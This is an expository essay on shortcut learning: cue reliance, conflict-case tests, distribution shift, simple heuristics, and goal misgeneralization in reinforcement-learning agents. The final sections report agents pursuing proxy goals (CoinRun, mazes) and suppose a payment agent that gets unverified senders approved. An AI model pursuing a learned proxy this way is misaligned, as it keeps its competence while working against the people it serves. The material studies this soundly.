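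Another difference is how many cases the network uses for each update. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) concludes that updating on the whole training set at once favours the shortcut, and updating on small random batches favours the core cue. In its experiments on coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias, while random noise in the images increased it. The paper's theory assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the two cues. This theory doesn't clearly contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose theorem requires large batches and whose simulations used 5,000 cases per batch.

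Li, Gai and Zhang also give a second definition of a shortcut, which compares pairs of cases that differ on one cue and agree on another. They prove that if a perfect cue exists, every imperfect model has a shortcut under this definition. This makes the definition less useful for deciding whether a model has done worse than its data allowed.

More data can sometimes remove a model's over-reliance on a cue. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used cues that depend on whether the number of ones in a hidden part of a bit string is odd or even. Longer strings make a cue less available. One test paired an 8-bit cue that was right 85% of the time with a second cue of varying length and reliability. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a plain feed-forward network and a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) learned the better cue in every combination. This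 makes over-reliance look less inevitable than Hermann and colleagues suggest.

A harder test mixed one perfect cue with five simple ones that were each right 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both networks usually failed to learn the perfect cue if it was 10 bits or longer, even though they fitted the training data almost perfectly. The transformer generally did better with unreliable cues and worse with complicated ones. The comparison is uneven, since the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters, but it suggests that availability depends on the model as well as the cue. A company that changes the model behind its payment agent should test the new one, even if the training data are the same.

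### The conflict-case test

A developer can apply the same idea to a real model:

1. List the candidate cues, including accidental ones such as the time of day when a request arrives.
2. Find or build conflict cases, in which two cues point to different answers and everything else stays as similar as possible.
3. Count how often the model follows each cue, and how often it follows neither.
4. Work out how the best classifier for the training data would decide the same cases.
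5. Subtract the optimal classifier's reliance from the model's.

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies the second and third steps to robots that follow instructions. During training, each task appeared with an irrelevant visual cue. The test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for another. The "shortcut rate" is the share of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that the cue accompanied in training. If the robot attempts the instructed task but drops the object, the failure does not count towards the shortcut rate.

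A control model trained with an uninformative cue can help show whether reversing the cue makes the task itself harder. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports such a test on models that rate image quality, some trained with a hint that correlated with the correct rating and others with a hint that was independent of it. For two hints that stated the quality directly, reversing the hint reduced the first group's rank correlation with human ratings from about 0.88 to roughly zero. The second group's correlation changed by less than 0.01, so the reversal had not made the task itself harder.

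The fourth step is the hardest with real data. If there are only a few cues, the developer can record each one as a column in a table and fit a statistical model to the table. Every cue is then equally easy to use, so the fitted model relies on each one only for its predictive value. For images or free text, such a table may leave out most of the relevant information.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use a more practical baseline. They train the same network twice, once on data in which the shortcut predicts the answer and once on data in which it doesn't, and compare the error rates on clean test images. They attribute the extra error to both the early layers, which mostly encode the shortcut, and the later layers, which mostly lose the core cue.

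This baseline measures how much the shortcut hurts accuracy on clean data, but not whether the training data justified relying on it. In one setting, a watermark matched the correct label in more than 99% of the training images. Following the watermark was the best rule for those images unless the network could recognise the objects just as reliably. If it couldn't, a network that followed the watermark would meet the training standard, even though its error rate on clean images rises.

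### The payment agent with a weaker address cue

Suppose the payment agent has only two cues. The purchase order is right 90% of the time and the sender's address is right 85% of the time. As before, each cue is equally reliable on genuine and fraudulent requests, and their errors are independent. The log-odds weights are 2.20 for the purchase order and 1.73 for the address, so the best rule is to follow the purchase order whenever the two disagree.

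They disagree on 22% of requests. The order is right on 13.5% of all requests while the address is wrong, and the reverse is true on 8.5%. If the agent follows the address in a random share r of these conflicts, its accuracy is

0.765 + 0.135 × (1 − r) + 0.085 × r = 0.90 − 0.05r

where 0.765 is the share of requests on which both cues are right. Even an agent that always follows the wrong cue therefore loses only five percentage points.

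To measure reliance, the company tests the agent on equal numbers of all four combinations of the two cues, which simplifies the reliance formula to 2r − 1. The best rule has r = 0 and a reliance of −1, so the shortcut bias is 2r.

| Conflicts in which the agent follows the address | Accuracy on ordinary test requests | Reliance on the address | Shortcut bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | −1.0 | 0 |
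| 25% | 88.8% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 85.0% | +1.0 | 2.0 |

(Hermann and colleagues give −1 to +1 as the range of the bias, but the difference between two scores in that range can be as large as 2.)

An ordinary held-out test barely shows the fault. With 1,000 test requests, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the company could not reliably tell the agent in the second row from the best possible one. It also wouldn't know that 90% was achievable unless it had calculated the optimal rule. But about 220 of the 1,000 requests would be conflicts, and an agent that followed the address in 55 of them would be easy to distinguish from one that never did. The company could run this comparison using only its existing records.

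Counting which cue wins is not enough to show that a model is at fault, because the same behaviour can be justified when the cues have different validities. In the earlier version with two cues, the address was right 90% of the time and the order 80%, so the best rule was to follow the address in every conflict. An agent that did so would have a reliance of +1 and a shortcut bias of 0. With the new validities, the same agent has a bias of 2.

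Real networks that rely too much on a cue can also do well on ordinary tests. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes image classifiers that were highly accurate on test images resembling their training data. Those trained with texture as a very reliable cue early on often failed when the texture pointed to the wrong answer or was missing. For the payment agent, the harm would also be greater if the address became less reliable after training.

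### How the test can mislead

The most serious risk is leaving out a cue. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and found that image classifiers relied mostly on texture while people relied on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the test offered only two options, and that the supposed texture cue also contained colour and fragments of shape. The texture cue also took up more of the image because it filled the background.

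Researchers removed one kind of information at a time from images and measured how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept. A standard network kept 80% when texture was reduced and 83% when the overall shape was disrupted. It kept only 28% when the image was cut into smaller pieces and shuffled, which destroys local shape. In that condition, people kept 76%, and a network of the same design with more modern training kept 62%. The standard network seems to have relied most on local shape, which was missing from the original comparison.

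The two kinds of removal differed in strength, so the figures do not quite show that texture is unimportant. In Burgert and colleagues' checks with similar settings, the texture filter left about half of the measurable texture, while shuffling the smaller pieces left less than a fifth of the measurable shape. They still seem right that when cues conflict, a model can follow one because it is conspicuous, even if the model depends more on another in ordinary cases. Using both conflict and removal tests is safer than using either alone.

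Test cases can also be so unnatural that the result means little. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) re-examined the images from the 2018 experiment in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. When classifiers could use any label they had learned, their label matched the shape in only 4% of the images, the texture in 21%, and neither in most. People often disagreed about the textures too. With cleaner images that showed one cue at a time, the classifiers recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

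The usual score is a ratio, so it hides this problem. As Kim and colleagues point out, a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. Restricting the possible answers causes a similar distortion. If a model's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that allows only "cat" or "dog" will record that it recognised a cat. It is therefore better to allow every answer and report how often the model follows each cue and how often it follows neither.

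Editing payment requests can cause the same problem. Suppose a tester creates a conflict by replacing a supplier's address with an unfamiliar one, but leaves the old address in the signature. An agent may then refuse the request because the two addresses don't match, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it relies on the sender's address. Using real conflicts from the company's records avoids this problem, although there may be too few for some combinations of cues.

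Average accuracy can hide a serious fault in a rare group of cases. In the XOR task with 1% exceptions, a network that follows only the shortcut is right 99% of the time but wrong on every exception. The payment agent might usually follow the purchase order but switch to the address whenever an invoice is in a foreign currency. If such invoices make up 2% of requests, its overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points. Conflict cases reveal the fault only if the company counts those with foreign-currency invoices separately, and a random sample of 1,000 requests would contain just four or five of them. The company would have to search its records for more, or build them.

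## Calculating what a change between training and deployment will cost

A payment agent that prefers the weaker of two cues loses at most five percentage points while deployment resembles training, but it can lose eight times as much after a change. The size of the loss depends on how the change affects the cue, so it is useful to classify distribution shifts by that effect.

| What changes | Example for the payment agent |
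|---|---|
| The cue's validity falls | Many suppliers switch to shared mail services, and their addresses no longer reveal who is writing |
| The cue's validity reverses | Suppliers move to new addresses, and fraudsters take over the old ones |
| The cue disappears | Requests start to arrive through a web form that records no address |
| Conflict cases become common | The company buys a business whose honest suppliers have orders but are not yet on file |
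| The costs of errors change | Invoices get larger, so each fraud costs more |
| Someone manipulates the cue | Fraudsters learn that the agent trusts familiar addresses and break into mailboxes |

These categories overlap. For example, manipulation usually lowers a cue's validity, which makes conflicts more common. Manipulation needs its own row because how much of it occurs depends on the rule the agent uses.

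### The payment agent when its best cue fails

The original agent's address cue has a validity of 0.90, and its purchase order and writing style cues have validities of 0.80 each. We can calculate how much a change would reduce the agent's performance by keeping its rule fixed and substituting the new validities.

If the address now has validity a, the address-only rule is right in a share a of cases. The majority rule is right whenever the order and the style are both right, which happens in 64% of cases. In another 32% exactly one of them is right, and the address decides. So for the majority rule

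accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32a

Suppose a share p of requests carry uninformative addresses, which are right half the time. The address-only rule then scores a = 0.90(1 − p) + 0.50p = 0.90 − 0.40p, which is lower than the order-only rule's score when p exceeds 0.25.

| Addresses in deployment | Validity | Address only | Majority of three | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.90 | 90.0% | 92.8% | 80.0% |
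| A quarter uninformative | 0.80 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 80.0% |
| Half uninformative | 0.70 | 70.0% | 86.4% | 80.0% |
| All uninformative | 0.50 | 50.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Reversed | 0.10 | 10.0% | 67.2% | 80.0% |

A company can't look up p in its records, but it can judge whether more than a quarter of addresses are likely to become worthless. Accuracy falls linearly as p rises, so if the company is unsure about p, only its average estimate matters.

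The majority rule loses about a third as much accuracy as the address-only rule, and it falls below the order-only rule only if the address is right less than half the time. This protection depends on the other cues staying reliable. When fraudsters also copied the suppliers' writing style, the majority rule's accuracy dropped to 57.8%.

Some of the loss is unavoidable if the address becomes worthless, because no rule can get more than 80% from the other two cues. The majority rule still does as well as any, while the address-only rule scores 30 points below the best. If the address is reversed instead, a company that notices can recover everything it lost, because a cue that is wrong nine times in ten is as informative as one that is right nine times in ten. The majority rule would score 92.8% if it read the address backwards.

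In the over-reliance example, the order had a validity of 0.90 and the address 0.85, and the agent followed the address in a share r of conflicts. Its loss compared with always following the order is

loss = r × (validity of the order − validity of the address)

Following the address in a fraction r of conflicts lowers the agent's score by 0.05r before the shift. If the address becomes uninformative, the loss grows to 0.40r, and conflicts rise from 22% to 50% of requests. An agent with r = 0.25 would drop from 88.8% to 80%, assuming it still follows the address in a quarter of conflicts.

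### The same accuracy at different cost

Addresses can become uninformative if they turn random for everyone or if fraudsters take over mailboxes until their addresses look as good as genuine ones. The original agent's majority rule scores 80% in both cases. Out of 1,000 requests, half of them genuine, it pays 100 frauds and refuses 100 honest suppliers when addresses are random, but pays 164 frauds and refuses 36 honest suppliers after a mailbox takeover. If a paid fraud costs four times as much as a refused supplier, the totals are 500 and 692 units. The order-only rule costs 500 in both cases, so it is the better rule after a mailbox takeover.

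When a cue disappears, the result depends on how the software handles the missing value. If it treats a missing address as unfamiliar, the majority rule pays only when the order and the style both look right, so it pays 20 frauds and refuses 180 honest suppliers, at a cost of 260. If it treats a missing address as familiar, the rule pays 180 frauds and refuses 20 honest suppliers, at a cost of 740. Accuracy is 80% either way, and a programmer may have made the choice without considering fraud.

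Costs can also change while every cue stays the same. The majority rule is too lenient once a paid fraud costs four times as much as a refused supplier. The rule should also be more cautious when the share of fraudulent requests rises, because any given request is then less likely to be genuine.

### Losses measured in trained models

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) compared a cue that disappears with one that remains but stops being informative. They trained networks to tell dogs from cats, with a faint watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They scored each network by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat.

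| Test images | Trained with an informative watermark | Trained with the watermark on half of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark as informative as in the first group's training | 92.3% | 88.7% |
| No watermark | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Watermark on half of each class | 79.0% | 88.6% |

The first group lost 6 points when the watermark was removed and 13 when it appeared at random. This is probably because removing the watermark changes all images' ratings in a similar way and leaves much of their order intact, while a random watermark pushes some cats above some dogs. The score depends only on that order, so it may understate the harm from removal. A network that treats a missing watermark as a sign of a cat could label many dogs as cats without losing points.

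Tanaka and colleagues tested a model that predicts which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a problem. Both algorithms use only the ranking of candidate solutions, so stretching the scale of the scores without changing their order does not affect them. But stretching reduced the share of variation the model could explain (R²) from 0.85 to 0.23. A model limited to features that stretching cannot alter had an R² of 0.45 both before and after stretching. By these figures, the limited model would do better overall if more than about 65% of deployment problems had stretched scales.

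Reversal did more damage to the robots in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, a study from October 2026. In one simulated test, the training recordings showed each of two tasks from its own camera angle, and the researchers then swapped the angles. A policy called π0 succeeded in 70% of trials with the original pairing and in none after the swap. In 99% of the swapped trials, it attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. A smaller policy, SmolVLA, fell from 62% to 10% but never attempted the wrong task. It apparently followed the instruction but performed badly from an unfamiliar angle, a different problem that failure counts alone would not have distinguished from π0's.

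*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports measurements for conflict cases, using photographs of ten kinds of object with an added texture. The researchers left pretrained image networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of each.

| Texture matched the object in training | Accuracy at the same match rate | Accuracy with a conflicting texture | Accuracy with the texture removed |
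|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9% | 56.9% | 65.9% |
| 75% | 91.3% | 44.9% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 35.6% |

If a share q of the images in deployment have conflicting textures and the rest have matching ones, the classifiers in the bottom row will score 1 − 0.886q. They are more accurate than those in the top row until conflicts reach somewhere between 40% and 50% of the images. A developer who chose by accuracy on matching images would pick the classifiers that lose the most accuracy in a shift.

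The share of conflict cases can also change which of two language models is better. Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, using small edits to add or remove a hidden constraint like the one in the car-wash question. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered all of the questions with a constraint and 82% of those without one. DeepSeek R1 correctly answered 96% and 88%. Opus is therefore more accurate overall only if more than 60% of questions contain a hidden constraint, which seems unlikely in ordinary use. Neither model is current, and the gap between them is small, but the example shows why a test of only conflict cases can rank models wrongly. Training can also overcorrect. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, found that four methods for making models resist misleading hints reduced the influence of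 correct hints about as much.

How often a model follows a shortcut is a poor guide to how much harm results. In *Spurious Tool Use*, one marker phrase raised unnecessary searches by 39.2 points but lowered accuracy by only 1.4, so most of the harm was wasted searches. A different marker raised searches by only 9.5 points but lowered accuracy by 11.8.

### When relying on a cue makes it worse

So far p has been a fixed number, but fraudsters choose whether to attack the address, and the agent's rule affects their choice.

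Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for $10,000. Without a stolen mailbox, the chance of payment is 10% under the address-only rule and 7.2% under the majority rule. With a stolen mailbox, the address always looks right, and the chances rise to 100% and 36%. A stolen mailbox is therefore worth $9,000 to someone attacking the address-only agent and $2,880 to someone attacking the majority agent. If breaking into a mailbox costs $5,000, it is profitable only against the address-only agent. Once every fraudster attacking that agent has broken into one, the agent approves every fraud and still refuses a tenth of honest suppliers, so it is right 45% of the time. The majority agent is still right 92.8% of the time against the same fraudsters, because none of them has a reason to break in.

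*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) accounts for this response when training a decision rule. Some lenders use people's mobile phone records to predict whether they will repay a loan. The paper cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which increasing the amount they could borrow was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. In a field experiment in Kenya, rules that took into account how hard each behaviour is to fake did substantially better than standard machine learning. The method gives up some fit to the original data so that the rule fits better once people have responded to it.

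Sellers have a similar incentive when AI agents do the shopping. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a shopping agent chose among eight products 200 times. A second model then saw which products had sold and rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, under instructions not to invent features. Any sales gained this way come from the wording, since the product did not change.

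### Do simple rules survive change?

Two bodies of research seem to disagree about how well simple rules work when conditions change. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) defends the "unstable-world principle" that simple heuristics tend to work well when the future may differ unpredictably from the past, and complex algorithms when conditions are stable. The research on shortcuts describes networks that learn a simple rule and fail as soon as conditions change.

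Katsikopoulos and colleagues' main example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the share of US doctor visits that were for flu. Its engineers chose 45 variables from 50 million search queries. After the model missed the 2009 swine flu outbreak, they expanded it to about 160 variables. The expanded model overestimated the share in 100 of 108 weeks between 2011 and 2013, and Google shut it down in 2015.

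The researchers compared it with the recency heuristic, which predicts that this week's share will equal the latest one reported by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), usually last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, the average errors were:

| Forecast | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| Same as last week | 0.20 |
| Same as a year earlier | 0.73 |

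*Psychological AI* reports an average relative error of 9% for the heuristic and 20% for Google. These figures slightly favor the heuristic because they use the CDC's final numbers, which it revised after the week was over. With the initial reports that a forecaster would have had, the errors were 0.27 points for the heuristic and 0.42 for Google. A regression on the same single data point had a smaller error than both, at 0.24.

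*Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Castle, 2021) argues that the recency heuristic did well because it adapts, not because it is simple. Suppose the flu level varies around an average, which then jumps by D and stays there. A model that keeps forecasting the old average will be wrong by about D every week. The recency heuristic, which forecasts last week's level, is wrong by about D only once, and then its forecasts centre on the new average. But each of its errors contains last week's random variation as well as this week's, which doubles the variance. Over a long period, the heuristic has the smaller squared error if the jump is larger than the standard deviation of the weekly variation.

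Castle also points out that always predicting a constant is even simpler, and usually useless. The recency heuristic's forecasts are too low during exponential growth. If cases double every week, its forecast will always be half the true number. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, tried adding the latest week's change to the forecast, which reduced the average error slightly on the flu data. With weekly doubling, that forecast would still be 25% too low.

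Complex models can adapt too. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* combined Google's estimates with past flu levels and kept updating the weights. Its errors were 16.0% to 52.7% smaller than those of a model that used past flu levels alone. *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, using data from the previous three weeks. This cut the error by 44% overall and by 80% in the 2012/13 season, when Google's errors were large.

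### Few parameters and stable cues

The apparent contradiction comes largely from two meanings of "simple". Katsikopoulos and colleagues mean a rule with few numbers to estimate from data. In research on shortcuts, a simple cue is one that is easy to extract, though the network that uses it may have billions of parameters. Having few numbers to estimate makes a rule less likely to fit chance patterns in small samples, but to keep working after a shift, the rule needs either a cue whose relation to the criterion stays the same or a way to learn the new relation quickly.

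These two properties can be tested separately, because they occur in every combination:

| | The relation held, or the model kept relearning it | The relation changed and the model did not adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no estimated parameters | Last week's flu level: error of 0.20. Purchase order only: still 80% after the mailbox takeover | Last year's flu level: error of 0.73. Address only: from 90% to 50% |
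| Many estimated parameters | Google's estimates corrected with recent data: 44% less error | Google Flu Trends alone: error of 0.38. The π0 robot policy: from 70% to 0% |

The comparison within the top row is the most informative. Copying last week's figure and copying last year's are equally simple and involve no estimation, but one error is more than three times the other. The stability of the cue, rather than simplicity, can explain this difference.

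The distinction explains most of the evidence, but the number of parameters may also have contributed to Google's failure, since anyone who picks 45 variables from 50 million queries will probably include some that fitted by chance. Katsikopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Google can separate the causes, because the company kept the algorithm secret.

The explanation would also be circular if "stable" only meant that the cue had turned out to work, so we need a reason to expect stability before seeing the result. Last week's flu level is a recent measurement of what is being predicted, so it misleads only when the level changes a lot within a week. Searches can rise even when flu doesn't, because news reports about flu can make healthy people curious. The company could likewise have guessed that a purchase order in its own records would be harder to fake than an address.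 But such reasons only make stability more likely, and the purchase order would also fail as a cue if fraudsters got into the records.

### When training data cannot tell two cues apart

All these calculations need to know how far the model relies on each cue. Sometimes the training data contain no information about that.

Suppose that in the company's records every genuine request had a familiar address and a matching order, and every fraud had neither. An agent that follows the address will score 100% on these records, and so will one that follows the order or switches between them at random. Now suppose that in deployment the two cues conflict in a share c of requests, and the order is always right. If the agent follows the address in a share r of these conflicts, its accuracy will be

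accuracy = 1 − cr

With c = 0.3, that could be anything from 70% to 100%. More records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because none would contain a conflict.

This happened in the robot study, where a robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In training, the instruction "left" always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and "right" with a green cup and a bare table. SmolVLA and a variant built on a different pretrained vision-language model both succeeded in every trial with these pairings. When the researchers swapped the cues, SmolVLA succeeded in 47.5% of trials and followed the cues in 27.5%. The variant followed the cues in every trial and never succeeded. Each model was trained only once, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

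A different random seed can change a model's behaviour without changing its test score, as *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) notes. In the robot study, another SmolVLA variant followed the camera angle in 17% of swapped trials on average over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the runs must have differed widely. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) raises the same concern about medical imaging, where a difference between two individual models may reflect their random seeds more than their designs.

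Testing on a random held-out part of the data does not help, because a shortcut is equally present in both parts. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) points this out for text length in fake-news detection. In their reply, Katsikopoulos and colleagues distinguish such a test from one on a different population, such as later years or other regions. Testing on a different population can separate two cues, but only if the cues sometimes disagree in that population.

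A developer also cannot rely on the heat maps that many tools produce to show which parts of an image mattered to a network. Clark and colleagues tried five popular methods, and all of them highlighted the watermark whether or not it had been informative in training, even for networks that had never seen one. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether it had been informative in training explained at most 3%.

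Even a small number of conflict cases helps. If the payment agent follows the order in all 20 such test cases, the company can be 95% confident that r is below about 14%. With c = 0.3, the agent's accuracy would then be at least 96%, provided the test cases resemble the conflicts it will meet in deployment. This applies only to the two cues the company thought to separate. If genuine requests had also always arrived during office hours, in training and in all 20 test cases, the agent could still be relying on the time of day.

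## When an agent pursues the cue as its goal

Until now the payment agent has only judged requests, so each wrong answer affected one payment. An agent that can also take actions may use them to bring about whatever it learned to associate with reward in training. If that was a cue rather than what its designers rewarded, the agent can keep pursuing the cue even when the two no longer occur together.

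### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. One used CoinRun, a video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and collecting it ends the level. A program generates the levels, so an agent has to learn to play well in general instead of memorising a route.

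Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end. They picked up many coins by accident, so the raw score is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, their agent earned almost the same reward as before.

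Langosco and colleagues' other experiments used mazes:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | coin at the right-hand end | coin in a random place | ran to the end of the level |
| Maze with cheese | cheese in the upper right corner | cheese in a random place | went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | reward for reaching the line | a yellow gem and a red line | chose the gem 89% of the time |
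| Keys and chests | twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last game, opening a chest uses up a key, and only opening chests earns a reward. With five keys and ten chests, every key can open another chest. With ten keys and five chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent went out of its way to collect them anyway. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it was carrying.

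### How many exceptions does it take?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test, and larger shares improved it further.

The agents had little to gain from this change. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in about 55% of the levels where it has moved, the agent loses less than 1% of the total reward (0.02 × 0.45). Rare exceptions had much less effect in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, where the network kept relying on the shortcut. The difference is probably due to availability, since a coin is a single visible object and the XOR rule requires combining two inputs.

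Shah and colleagues used a different learning algorithm and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

The cheese maze was harder to fix. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as its cue until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner brings the agent close to the cheese, so an exception adds only a few steps. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin and doesn't go back loses the whole reward for that level. The number of exceptions in training may therefore matter less than how much reward the agent loses on each one.

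### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system, not just agents trained with rewards. As before, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. Several goals may fit the same behaviour, so the definition doesn't assume that an agent has one true goal.

One example is a game on a 14 × 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. If the agent is carrying a shield when a monster reaches it, the monster and the shield both disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain and apples once the monsters are gone.

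Shah and colleagues trained one agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it in episodes of 200 steps. The agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it got fewer apples than an agent trained on longer episodes. It still ate some apples, so its behaviour was somewhere between "always prefer shields" and the intended goal. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters, and its play was almost entirely normal.

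Nobody changed the rules or the layout between training and testing. The agent brought about the distribution shift by being good at the game.

### When two goals fit the same training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state formally when training cannot tell two goals apart. Let U be the utility that training rewards and Ũ some other utility. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for a utility if no other policy achieves more of it on average. Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if

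optimal policies for U = optimal policies for Ũ, in every training distribution.

U and Ũ diverge substantially if, in some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. Friedl and colleagues prove that if both conditions hold and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, the method may produce an agent that pursues Ũ in the new distribution.

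A simple example from Shah and colleagues meets both conditions. An assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices and scores each flight by a weighted sum of the price, the number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice's weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, but the assistant has learned 1, −5 and 2. The first three flights below are from the example, and the last two are added to show what happens later.

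| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| *Training:* non-stop, night, price 7 | **−10** | **9** |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |
| *Later:* non-stop, day, price 3 | **−3** | 3 |
| Non-stop, night, price 8 | −11 | **10** |

Both sets of weights favor the non-stop flight in training. Because the number of stops outweighed everything else, Alice's bookings did not show whether she liked or disliked high prices and night flights. When every flight on the list is non-stop, the assistant books an expensive night flight that she would have avoided. An agent can therefore make perfect choices in training from a single cue, even when those choices do not determine the rest of the goal.

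Friedl and colleagues show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. Real training methods also tend to favour cues that are easy to learn. In practice, an agent can fail even when its training doesn't fit the right and wrong goals equally well. The agent with the short episodes got points for apples and never for shields, so its training contained the information it needed. The cheese agent kept heading for the corner even when the cheese was often somewhere else nearby.

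### The proxy as a cue to reward

Researchers call a goal that stands in for the intended one a proxy. In ecological terms, a proxy is a cue to reward. In the CoinRun training levels, reaching the end always meant getting the coin, so reaching the end was a cue with a validity of 1, and an agent that pursued it did as well as one that pursued the coin.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses a version of the cheese maze in which researchers can set the cue's validity directly. The cheese is in the corner with probability 1 − α and otherwise in a random cell of an 11 × 11 grid, so "go to the corner" has a validity of almost exactly 1 − α.

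Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they may depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love. They also cite earlier research in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. This resembles the less-is-more effect in prediction, and the advantage likewise depends on the environment in which the proxy worked.

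Pursuing a cue differs from merely judging by it because the agent's competence survives the change. Suppose the payment agent follows the sender's address and can also try to get new addresses approved. Out of 1,000 requests, half of them genuine, the address looks wrong on 450 frauds and 50 honest requests. If the agent treats an approved address as its goal and gets a share s of these senders approved, it pays 50 + 450s frauds and refuses 50(1 − s) honest suppliers. With a paid fraud costing four times as much as a refused supplier,

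cost = 4(50 + 450s) + 50(1 − s) = 250 + 1,750s

| Share of senders it gets approved | Frauds paid | Honest suppliers refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| 50% | 275 | 25 | 1,125 |
| 100% | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |

An agent that cannot get addresses approved does no extra harm, while a fully competent one costs the company eight times as much. The competent agent also makes the cue useless, because an approved address cannot distinguish between senders once they all have one.

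Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a loss of competence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one can only cause accidents. This slightly overstates the difference, since an accident with a car or a power station can be very serious. But greater skill usually makes accidents less likely, and it makes an agent more effective at pursuing a wrong goal.

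### Does "goal" describe too much?

Langosco and colleagues tested whether the CoinRun agent was pursuing the wall at the end of the level as a goal or had only learned a habit of moving right. Their learning method trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin there made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. If the agent's goal had been the wall, it should have stopped there or come back, but it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

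"Move right" therefore describes the actor better than "go to the wall", although the critic had learned, roughly, to value the wall. Because these two parts of the agent had picked up different cues, it is doubtful that the agent had a single goal. Calling its behaviour a habit would also be incomplete, because it still had to find a way past obstacles it had never seen.

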